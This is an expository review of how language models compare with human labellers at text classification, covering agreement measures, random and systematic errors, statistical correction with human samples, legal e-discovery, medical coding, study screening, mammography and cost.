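A more detailed codebook can raise agreement considerably. One of the 14 studies asked whether a text about an international crisis discussed the adversary's domestic politics, and the coders' alpha was about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose to 0.64, though it helped that they had written the new rules and seen the texts before. The alphas of several recent models, which had no such advantage, also rose to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

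*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes a task in which people and models looked for evaluative language, words that express approval or disapproval. The guidelines did not state whether implied judgements counted, and neither the people nor the models agreed well enough for their labels to be used to train a classifier.

The best model depends on the task. Puschmann and Meyer (2026) compared five classifiers on news articles against 36,320 human coding decisions. Simpler and cheaper models did well at identifying political content and sorting it by issue. Large language models were better at the hardest task, detecting a text's stance on climate policies and movements.

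Prompts are harder to give advice on. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested every prompt style with each of six downloadable models on four political science tasks. Telling a model to play a role, or to reason step by step, improved some combinations of model and task and harmed others. Medium-sized versions of a model often matched or beat the larger ones. Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation they could explain. The two results are compatible, since a prompt that helps one model and harms another can have an average effect near zero. A researcher who copies a prompt from someone else's project can still lose accuracy, so McLaren and colleagues recommend testing each combination on human-coded samples first.

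Most of this evidence concerns English texts. GPT-4 was less accurate on tweets by politicians outside the United States, although its accuracy remained fairly high. Haman's review of earlier work cites a 2023 evaluation in which models did poorly in languages with little training data.

Labellers sometimes lack the information they need to decide. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models*, Mohammed, Adams and colleagues (2026) wanted to collect videos of people interacting emotionally. Two experts and two non-experts used only the title and description to decide whether to keep each of 1,047 videos. Their average agreement was 0.59 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa that works better when one category is rare. Replacing each person in turn with each of four models lowered the panel's agreement in all 16 cases, by 0.04 to 0.33. Qwen3.6, a model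 anyone can download, lowered it least (0.04 to 0.11), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it most (0.27 to 0.33).

The task was partly guesswork even for people. When some of the labellers watched 298 of the videos, the majority decision changed for 16 percent of them. The two experts also agreed with each other less (0.61) than one of them did with a non-expert (0.69). In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts? (2024)*, by contrast, replacing some human labelling with models kept agreement at or near the human level. Those tasks included deciding whether a change to a program fixes a particular warning, which a reader can usually work out from the code.

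The models in the video study also tended systematically to keep too many videos. Their precision and recall imply that they kept between 1.6 and 3.3 times as many as the panel's majority did. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which counted a two-to-two tie on the panel as a decision to discard.

### Random and systematic errors

A labeller's mistake is a *random error* if it could as easily have happened on another case or gone the other way, as when a tired coder clicks the wrong box. A *systematic error* recurs whenever a certain kind of case comes up.

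Taking the majority label from several people reduces random errors. Suppose three coders each mislabel 10 percent of posts in a yes-or-no task, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority label is wrong only if at least two of them mislabel the same post, which happens 2.8 percent of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Asking one model three times helps much less. When Törnberg reworded his instructions slightly, GPT-4's answers for the US tweets agreed with an alpha of 0.982, which means that two versions differed on only about five of the 500 tweets. GPT-4 got 33 wrong, so it must have made most of the same mistakes each time. Its high consistency therefore doesn't show that its labels were correct.

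Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In one of Haman's sarcastic posts, the writer claims to be "deeply impressed" by a mindfulness exercise that raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm. The other 48 labelled the post genuine praise, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

People make systematic errors too, especially when they share a supervisor or a badly worded rule, but they usually differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do. In a small example from *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two labellers rated a language model's answers on a five-level scale. One labeller was at first another language model, which never chose two of the five levels in 50 judgements. Replacing it with a person raised kappa from 0.42 to 0.54.

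Random errors can also distort a count. If 50 of 1,000 posts are threats and a labeller gets 10 percent of each kind wrong, the labeller finds 45 of the threats and wrongly flags 95 harmless posts. The count is 140 instead of 50, even though the labeller doesn't favour either label.

Systematic errors do the most harm when they affect one group more than another. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 sentences from Conservative manifestos with 1,000 from Labour ones, and 30 percent of each are about the economy. A model labels every Labour sentence correctly, but it mislabels 50 Conservative sentences as economic because they contain a phrase Conservatives often use. Its overall accuracy is 97.5 percent, but the measured share of economic sentences is 35 percent for the Conservatives and 30 percent for Labour. That difference is statistically significant on a standard test (p is about 0.02).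 Fifty mistakes spread evenly over both parties and in both directions would have left the two shares equal.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Baumann and colleagues measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets of published social science and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this category is more common in group A than in group B", once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted the conclusion from the model labels as wrong if only one of the two tests found a significant difference.

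| Labels from | Found a difference where there was none (%) | Missed a real difference (%) | Reversed a real difference (%) | Overall risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 32 | 4 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26 | 32 | 5 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29 | 37 | 7 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26 | 59 | 16 | 50 |
| Random labels | 8 | 93 | 4 | 53 |

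The overall risk is the sum of the three error rates divided by two, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. By this measure, the best model was wrong for almost a third of hypotheses. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 40 percent on average. High accuracy helped but did not guarantee a low risk. One task had an F1 of 0.93 and a 50 percent risk, which fits the manifesto example.

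Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, so ambiguity explains less here than in Nakamura and colleagues' study. On several tasks the models' errors also did more harm than random errors would have at the same F1, which suggests that they were systematic.

The figures probably overstate the danger in one respect, because a second team of human coders would also have overturned some of the borderline results. When a p-value is close to the 0.05 cutoff, a few changed labels can turn a right conclusion into a wrong one. False findings were most common, at close to 70 percent, where the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05. The comparison with random labels cannot show how many of these results a second human team would have overturned. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. Risk fell as models improved, but slowly among the best ones, by only five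 points between the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

A researcher who wants a particular answer can try many models and prompts and report only the combination that gives it. Baumann and colleagues found that this could produce a significant difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and for 70 percent with only the seven best models. They recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance and publish the results of every combination they try.

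Yang and his co-authors found a similar rate when they reran the published studies' own statistical analyses. Model labels changed the sign or significance of the estimate in 37 percent of cases, according to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, from the same reader's notes.

### Correcting an estimate with human labels

A small random sample of human labels can remove a model's systematic error from an estimate, even if nobody knows what causes the error. Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei introduced a general version of this idea in 2023 and called it *design-based supervised learning*, where "design" refers to how the researcher draws the sample.

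Suppose an agency has 10,000 injury reports and wants to know what share are falls. A model labels all the reports and marks 2,600, or 26 percent, as falls. The agency then picks 500 reports at random, and experts label them without seeing the model's answers.

| In the sample of 500 | Experts: fall | Experts: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: fall | 95 | 40 | 135 |
| Model: something else | 10 | 355 | 365 |
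| Total | 105 | 395 | 500 |

The model labelled 27 percent of the sample as falls and the experts 21 percent, so the model's figure is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 26 gives a corrected estimate of 20 percent.

The same correction works report by report, which allows a researcher to use it in a regression as well as for a simple share. Reports outside the sample keep the model's label, 1 for a fall and 0 for anything else. Each report in the sample gets

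corrected value = model's label + (expert's label − model's label) / probability of being sampled

Each report has a 500 / 10,000, or 0.05, probability of being sampled. If the model and the expert agree on a sampled report, its value stays the same. If the model wrongly called the report a fall, its value becomes 1 − 1 / 0.05 = −19, and if the model missed a fall, its value becomes 0 + 1 / 0.05 = 20. These values fall outside the range 0 to 1 because each sampled report represents 20 reports, most of which no expert has read. The sum over all 10,000 reports is 2,600 − 40 × 20 + 10 × 20 = 2,000, which is again 20 percent.

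The agency could also have used the experts' 21 percent alone, but the corrected estimate is more precise. The standard error, the typical size of the error from random sampling, is about 1.8 points for the experts' labels alone and 1.4 points for the corrected estimate. Without the model, the experts would have had to label about 860 reports instead of 500 to reach the same precision.

This benefit disappears if the model is poor. Suppose it had disagreed with the experts on 100 of the 500 reports instead of 50, with the same 6-point excess of falls. The corrected estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be about 2 points, and the agency would do better to ignore the model. More complex versions of the method limit this loss by giving a poor model less weight. The sample also has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If experts check only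 the reports that look difficult, they will find a higher error rate than the model has on the rest.

Baumann and colleagues found that the correction brought false findings down to the expected level, but the share of real differences it missed rose by up to 60 percentage points because the corrected estimates were so uncertain. Using only 100 human labels and no model gave a false finding about 10 percent of the time, against 30 to 40 percent for mixing human and model labels without a correction. Yang estimates that the correction becomes worthwhile at 600 to 1,000 or more human labels. That is a modest amount of work for an agency with 300,000 reports a year, but a project with 2,000 documents might as well have people label a large part of them.

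The correction also depends on the human labels being right. If the people who label the sample make systematic errors, the correction moves the estimate towards those errors. BLS's routine codes for injury events in 2011 matched the experts' reference labels only about half the time, so correcting a good model's estimate with a sample coded that way could have made it worse.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when the right label is unclear even to experts. If 100 of 1,000 posts could reasonably be labeled either way, and 180 of the other 900 are threats, the share of threats is between 18 percent (if none of the unclear posts count) and 28 percent (if all of them do).

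## Legal review, medical coding and medical screening

The comparisons so far mostly pit language models against crowd workers and students. Employers also pay people with years of training to do classification work, in fields where one wrong label can damage a lawsuit or delay a cancer diagnosis.

### Legal document review

In a US lawsuit, each side has to search its files for documents that the other side has requested and is entitled to see. Lawyers call these documents *responsive*, and finding them all can mean sorting hundreds of thousands of emails. A responsive document that reviewers miss might have changed the case, and it can cause trouble if it surfaces later. A false positive usually does less harm, because someone reads the document for nothing or the other side receives something useless.

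In *technology-assisted review*, which lawyers took up in the 2010s, people label some of the documents and a classifier trained on those labels ranks or sorts the rest. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) gave early evidence for the method from a 2009 research exercise. Teams searched 569,034 emails, of which typically only 0.6 percent were relevant to a topic. Two teams that used the method did better than the exercise's official assessors could have done by reading every email. The two teams' recall ranged from 69 to 87 percent and their precision from 67 to 88 percent. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, people and software had similar recall, but the software had higher precision.

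Language models can review documents using only a description of what to look for, without labelled examples. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR for Review, a tool from the software company Relativity, on 1,600 documents from a real case. The tool identified relevant documents with 89 percent recall and 85 percent precision. Its results were more mixed when it had to identify the legal issue a document concerned.

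Keeling, in *Results Are In*, describes a larger and harder test that his law firm, Redgrave, published in 2026. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry papers. A document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that the company had followed or broken federal rules, so a mention of opioids was not enough. Setting up the language model took 18 hours of lawyers' time. A team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours on the same documents with Relativity's older software. An expert then read a random 1,000 documents without seeing either side's decisions and judged 73 of them responsive. The published recall and precision imply these counts:

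| Expert's sample of 1,000 documents | Language model | Team with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found (of 73) | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Other documents flagged | 160 | 73 |

The language model found 17 more responsive documents and flagged 87 more that the expert had rejected. Most litigants would probably accept that trade-off in a high-stakes case.

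Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected that the two reviews had followed different rules. The team's review counted a document only if the older software had picked it and a junior contract lawyer had then marked it responsive, while no lawyer checked the language model's picks. When Cormack and Grossman applied the contract lawyers' decisions to those picks too, the language model's recall fell to 59.5 percent, below the older software's 64 percent. Without the lawyers' decisions on either side, recall was 97.2 percent for the older software and 88 percent for the language model.

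The older software's 97.2 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the software passed 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to the team, and three quarters of a collection will contain nearly all the responsive documents. Still, the figure shows that most of the misses came from the lawyers, who saw about 71 of the 73 responsive documents and rejected 24 of them. The reanalysis therefore weakens the claim that the language model is better than the older software, but not the finding that it did better than the lawyers.

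Cormack and Grossman attribute the rejections to different ideas of what counted as responsive. They measure agreement by *overlap*, the number of documents that both reviewers marked responsive divided by the number that at least one of them did. The contract lawyers and the expert had an overlap of 0.32. In earlier studies, pairs of professional reviewers had overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35, and one expert who repeated his own work reached only 0.60 to 0.81. The language model's overlap with the expert was 0.42 counting only its more confident labels and 0.28 counting its "marginal" labels too. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

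Cormack and Grossman also trained their own classifier, which was about ten years old, on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels. It did about as well as the language model and agreed with the expert slightly more (0.36) than the contract lawyers did. BLS's injury classifier also did better than the people who labeled its training data. Cormack and Grossman have an obvious interest in their own method, just as Keeling's article appeared on Relativity's website, but the Redgrave data are open to other researchers.

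Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out two more weaknesses in the human checks. First, the team's quality check reported that the team had caught 100 percent of the responsive documents. That check sampled only the documents set aside, so it could not detect those that lawyers had read and wrongly rejected. Second, after seeing the language model's reasons for 151 documents he had marked not responsive, the expert changed 10 of them to responsive. By his revised labels, he had found 73 of 83 responsive documents the first time, or 88 percent, about the same as the language model's score. Nobody tested whether reading the model's reasons could also have led him to change correct decisions.

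Lawyers must also withhold *privileged* documents, such as confidential legal advice, and missing one discloses it to the opponent. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) recommends that people check a model's privilege labels, because the supervising attorney remains responsible for them.

Some legal classification is closer to bookkeeping, such as checking law firms' invoices for breaches of billing rules. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models and people did this line by line. The best models reached an F-score of 81 percent, and the best human group reached 43 percent. All the researchers work for Onit, a legal software company, so an independent replication would be useful.

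### Turning patient records into codes

After a patient leaves hospital, a coder reads the record and assigns a code to each diagnosis that affected the stay. The US list, ICD-10-CM, has more than 70,000 codes, compared with 840 in BLS's list of occupations. The codes affect the hospital's income because many insurers pay a fixed sum for each stay, based on which group of similar cases it belongs to. A missing code can put a stay in a lower-paid group, and an unjustified code can lead to an overpayment that the insurer may dispute.

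The cost of a coding error varies widely. In *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026) deleted 20 diagnosis codes linked to expensive cases, one at a time, from past admissions. For 14 of the 20, the US payment group never changed. Deleting the code for acute kidney failure changed it in 3.6 percent of nearly 3,000 admissions, and deleting a code for a heart defect changed it in 8 of 11.

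Labelling a social media post usually takes one decision about a few sentences. A discharge summary often runs to more than 2,000 words, and the coder has to decide which conditions to code, leaving out old illnesses that played no part in the stay. If a record needs ten codes and a coder gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the whole record is right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional coders agreed on only 60 to 80 percent of complex cases.

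General-purpose language models did badly at medical coding at first. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, asked models for the codes that matched official descriptions. GPT-4 did best, giving the exact ICD-10-CM code 33.9 percent of the time, according to *AI integration in nephrology*. The models often returned codes that were too general, and some that did not exist. This largely tested memory, and few human coders could recall 70,000 codes either.

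Further training teaches language models to match medical codes to their descriptions more easily than it teaches them to code real clinical notes. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (2025) describes models trained on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions. Their exact matches on descriptions rose from under 1 percent to 97 percent. After additional training, they reached 69 percent on real clinical notes.

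Giving a model the codebook to search also helps. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on records from one hospital. A code was "rare" if it appeared at most 100 times in the training data and "common" if it appeared more than 1,000 times. The last column covers injuries and their causes, for which the rules require several matching codes. The scores are F1.

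| System | Rare codes | Common codes | Common injury codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from memory | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fixed sequence of steps | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to search the codebook | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The trained classifier did poorly on rare codes because it had seen few examples of them. The language models had a different problem, which was missing codes for where an injury happened. A patient who breaks a wrist in a fall at home needs a code for the fracture, one for the fall and one for the place. The record doesn't indicate that the place needs a code, so the coder has to know that the rules require one. In 83 percent of the cases where the searching models missed a place code, it had never come up in their searches. Stronger models than Claude Opus 4.6 came out later in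 2026 and may search more thoroughly.

An F1 of 0.6 should be judged against what human coders can reach, which is less than 1. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (2026) describes an audit of 110 notes that two annotators had coded separately. Their codes overlapped by 73 percent on average, which corresponds to an F1 of roughly 0.84. Two clinical coders judged 90 percent of one annotator's codes and 86 percent of the other's to be defensible, so much of the disagreement was a matter of style. Three language models gained between 7 and 13 points of F1 when they followed the style of the annotator whose codes served as the reference. These notes are a different kind of record from those Yock and colleagues used, but style alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.6 and 0.84.

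Easy cases can also inflate a system's score. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* (2026) reports an F1 score of 71 percent for a hospital coding model trained on 500,000 episodes of care. Many of the test cases were kidney dialysis sessions, which software already codes automatically. Without them, the score was 58 percent.

The largest recent study of certified coders tested AI as an assistant, with a person making the final decision. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, followed ten specialists at a hospital in Taiwan for 13 weeks and 10,688 records. Each week, a random rotation decided whether a specialist worked by hand or with one of three models. The work took less time with all three models. Dai and colleagues report that accuracy was maintained, although the trial mainly examined time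 and satisfaction. An eleventh specialist, close to retirement, withdrew because they did not want to use the software.

The best of the three models, a small language model further trained on the hospital's own records, had an F1 score of 0.78 during the trial. Its score was 0.64 at a second hospital, where doctors wrote their records differently. A vendor's score from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to how well a system will do at another.

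*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) tested how software suggestions affect the speed and accuracy of clinical coding. Fifteen health workers coded 20 notes each, and the software suggested five to seven codes for half of the notes. The suggestions cut the median time on long notes by 46 percent but made no clear difference on short ones. Accuracy rose from 62 to 67 percent on long notes and from 60 to 70 percent on short ones, but with only 300 notes, both increases could be due to chance. The trial did not test software that assigns codes alone, so it gives little support for replacing certified coders on full hospital records.

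### Screening studies for medical reviews

A *systematic review* combines all the studies that address a medical question. The researchers search databases, often get thousands of results, and use the titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. Medical researchers usually report *sensitivity*, another name for recall, and *specificity*, the share of irrelevant papers that a screener correctly excludes.

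*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested otto-SR, a system of language models, on 32,357 search results from five published reviews. The system had a sensitivity of 96.7 percent and a specificity of 97.9 percent, compared with 81.7 and 98.1 percent for graduate-level researchers who screened the same material.

Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 50 belong in the review. At these rates, the researchers would find 41 of the 50 and wrongly keep 189 others. Otto-SR would find 48 and wrongly keep 209, so someone would have to read and reject 20 more papers to gain seven more relevant studies.

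A missed study can change medical advice. Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and two people checked every discrepancy. With the additional studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and a third no longer showed one. The published reviews are therefore imperfect reference labels, and some of otto-SR's apparent false positives in the first test may have been studies that the reviews should have included.

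Other models have been less reliable at finding every relevant study. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) tested six models from 2023 and 2024. In a set of 800 abstracts, half of them relevant, the most sensitive model found every relevant abstract, while the best person found 77.5 percent. On 119,695 real search results, the best combinations of model and instructions found between 76 and 100 percent of the relevant abstracts, but only 0.4 to 9.6 percent of the abstracts they selected were relevant. At 0.4 percent, a person would have to check 250 abstracts to find one relevant study. This share was much lower than in the first test mostly because relevant abstracts are rare in a real search, an effect that a test with equal numbers cannot show.

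Accuracy also depends on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) compares three models on five reviews. At the abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90 to 100 percent of the eligible studies, while Qwen 2.5 found 77 to 89 percent. One of the reviews had only 20 eligible studies, so each missed study lowered the result for that review by 5 percentage points.

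Some of the abstracts that a model misses are harmless losses because researchers would have rejected the paper after reading it in full. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025) describes a review in which GPT-4o caught every study that the researchers finally included, even though in some rounds it agreed with as few as 58 percent of their decisions to keep an abstract. It would have cut the screening work by 65 to 85 percent.

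### Breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that, from April 2021 to December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this standard process or to one with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

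Mammograms have better reference labels than legal documents, because doctors may later find a cancer that the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues therefore also counted *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

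| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Radiologists' reading workload was 44 percent lower in the AI group in the trial's interim results. Since the standard process uses two readings, this implies that only one radiologist read nearly nine in ten of the group's mammograms. False alarms, which send healthy women for further tests, occurred at about the same rate with AI (1.5 percent) as without it (1.4 percent).

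The evidence on interval cancers is less conclusive. They were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The trial aimed to show that AI support did not raise their rate by more than 20 percent, and it narrowly met that standard.

The increase in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the additional cancers would all otherwise have appeared within two years, the two numbers would have been about equal. Many of them would therefore probably have surfaced later, or perhaps never. Finding a slow cancer early may save a life or lead to treatment the woman did not need, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell which.

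A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. For most women, the trial compared one radiologist using AI software with two working without it. It used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country. A programme with less experienced radiologists might do worse, particularly if they trust the software's marks too readily.

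### When a machine matches professionals

For a trained classifier, the number of examples per category probably matters more than the number of categories. Models did well at yes-or-no screening and worse with 70,000 diagnosis codes, but BLS's classifier beat a professional process at assigning 1,400 codes for the source of an injury. It had learned from 1.2 million short descriptions, more than 800 per code. The hospital model in Taiwan learned from 100,656 long records, out of a collection that contained 11,991 different codes. Even with ten codes per record, that would be only about 84 examples per code. Language models need far fewer examples, but their input must include the deciding facts and rules. The codes for where an injury happened are an example of what goes wrong when a rule applies but nothing in the text indicates it.

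AI is also more likely to outperform people at tasks they do poorly. In legal review and abstract screening, people read thousands of documents to find the few that matter, and they missed a substantial share of those. Software does not get bored, so even with moderate judgement it can do better than a tired professional. Its advantage should be smaller over a specialist who spends an hour on one difficult case, but none of these comparisons tested that.

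A model that flags more items will find more of the relevant ones but also produce more false positives. That trade-off suits abstract screening, where a researcher can dismiss a false positive in a few minutes, much better than medical billing, where each unjustified code may be an overcharge.

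## Speed and cost

A language model labels a short text in seconds, while a person needs anything from half a minute to several minutes. But labelling is only one step in the job. Someone also has to write the codebook, test the model, check at least some of its labels and correct the wrong ones:

total time = set-up + model run + human checking and correction

A faster model shortens only the model's running time. If people spend most of the hours checking its output, an instant model would save little more time than a slow one.

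### Where the hours go

*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for most of these terms. The study used 414 transcripts of people aged 3 to 88 telling a story from six pictures. In one story, a dog fails to catch a mouse and later steals sausages from a boy who is busy getting his balloon out of a tree. A coder decides which of 17 elements each transcript contains. For example, the speaker may mention that the dog wanted the sausages (a goal), pulled at them (an attempt) or ate them (an outcome).

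A trained coder needs about 10 minutes per story, so coding all the stories by hand would have taken an estimated 69 hours. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models tested, took about 3 hours and cost less than 5 yuan (under a dollar). People then spent 21 hours checking every story, at about 3 minutes each. The whole process took 24 hours, 65 percent less time than coding by hand.

If the model had been instant, the job would still have taken 21 hours, a saving of 70 percent. To save much more, people would have to check fewer stories or check them faster.

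The 24 hours exclude set-up. Experts in child language wrote the instructions and refined them in repeated trials, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this took. Two people also each coded 64 of the stories independently to test the models, which took another 21 hours at 10 minutes per story. A careful project without AI would also have had a second person code a sample to check whether the coders agree, so the fairest comparison counts testing time for both methods.

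| | By hand (hours) | With the model (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding all 414 stories | 69 | 0 |
| Model run | 0 | 3 |
| Checking all 414 stories | 0 | 21 |
| Additional coding of 64 test stories | 11 | 21 |
| Total | 80 | 45 |

By this count, the saving is a little over 40 percent. A larger project would save a larger share, because it would not need a larger test set. With ten times as many stories, the saving would be a little over 60 percent.

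Zhao and colleagues do not report how accurate the labels were after checking. DeepSeek-R1's own labels agreed with the coders' at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.87 between the two coders. Someone who spends 3 minutes on a story instead of 10 probably misses some of the model's mistakes.

Speed and cost also depend on where the model runs. The three online models each took 10 to 30 minutes to code the 64 test stories. A smaller model on a rented graphics processor took about 38 hours, or 36 minutes per story, which is more than three times as long as a person needs. It cost 77 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 and agreed with the human coders much less (a kappa of 0.53). It processed fewer than five tokens per second, which is very slow for a model of its size, so better-configured hardware would have shortened the run a lot. Some organisations must run a model themselves because they cannot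 send recordings of children or patients to another company's servers.

### The price of a label

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared people and models on Reddit comments containing the word "they" or one of its forms. The labellers decided whether the word meant several people, one specific person, or anyone of a certain kind, as in "any expert worth their salt". Hartmann paid 41 crowd workers who listed English language among their skills, and a few local linguistics students.

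| Labeller | Accuracy (%) | Cost per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers with English-language skills | 68.5 | $40.98 |
| Local students | 80.8 | $68.75 |
| Majority vote of both groups | 86.2 | |
| Best model (Kimi K3 with web search) | 94.5 | no figure given |
| Best person (a local student) | 95.7 | $68.75 |

The gap between the students and the crowd workers could be due to chance, because there were only seven students. The best student also labelled only about a quarter of the comments.

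Screening the crowd workers for attention and accuracy raised their cost to $93.33 per 100 usable comments, because Hartmann discarded the labels of 23 of the 41 workers but still had to pay them. Without screening, 100 correct labels cost about $60 from the crowd workers and $85 from the students, but that comparison is useful only to a buyer who can tell which labels are correct.

People took one to two hours to classify 100 comments. Hartmann did not time the models but estimates that they take seconds to minutes per comment and can run at any hour. The fees for the models were far lower than the wages. Hartmann declines to give a figure, arguing that the price charged for a model is not its full cost.

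AI companies may sell their services at a loss, so the same work would cost more on a university's own computers. This may not change the comparison with student labellers much. Hartmann cites a project by Morin and Marttinen Larsson in which GPT-5 labelled more than 140,000 lines of text for $104, with 98 to 99 percent accuracy. At the students' rate, that many labels would cost about $96,000. The tasks differ, but even if the true cost of using GPT-5 were ten times the fee, it would be about $1,000.

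Ren and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model uses far less energy and water than a person doing the same work. Hartmann objects that they studied a mid-sized model writing 500 words, without the lengthy reasoning newer models do, and that they counted a share of the person's entire environmental footprint toward the task.

The third reason seems the most important for a small project. Hartmann's instructions contradicted themselves, because a general rule classed words like "everyone" as generic but a specific line classed them as plural. The models followed the specific line. Many of the people followed the general rule, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. Without human labellers, the project would have saved their wages but kept the flaw. Hartmann also points out that students who lose this work miss some of their training.

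### How fast prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a model with the same score cost 0.04 cents per question.

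That example is a 750-fold drop, much faster than the average. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found slower declines of 5-fold to 10-fold per year. All these figures hold performance constant, so an employer who switches to the strongest model every year may not pay any less.

The model's price now hardly matters for short texts. Haman's best models could label 50,000 posts for about $1 to $5 in 2025, so a further 13-fold fall in price would save only a few dollars. Cheaper models help more with long documents, such as hospital records. They also make it affordable to have several models label each case and accept the majority's answer, as a tool at the UK Department for Transport does.

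### Hours saved in offices

Few organisations publish hours for the same job with and without AI. The law firm Redgrave's test on opioid documents comes closest. The team took 1,123 hours, and setting up the language model took 18. The 18 hours leave out reading the documents that the model flagged, about 10,000 going by the expert's sample, which would take about 330 hours at the team's pace. Including that reading would reduce the saving from 98 percent to about 70 percent, close to the figure for the Mandarin stories before testing.

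The UK government has published more about Consult, a tool for sorting responses to public consultations. Departments run about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Normally, officials or consultants read some of the answers, draw up a list of themes, then read every answer and assign themes to it. Consult drafts the list from all the answers, the policy team edits it, and a language model assigns the themes.

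The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies, received 50,114 responses in 2025. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about 2 hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have checked every one. In other trials a typical check took about 20 seconds, and at that rate they could have checked about 4,000 answers.

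These 24 hours also covered only part of the analysis. Policy experts individually analysed the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups, and the Commission separately considered two campaigns totalling 4,146 responses (Independent Water Commission, 2025). The government does not report how long sorting by hand would have taken, so the saving remains unmeasured.

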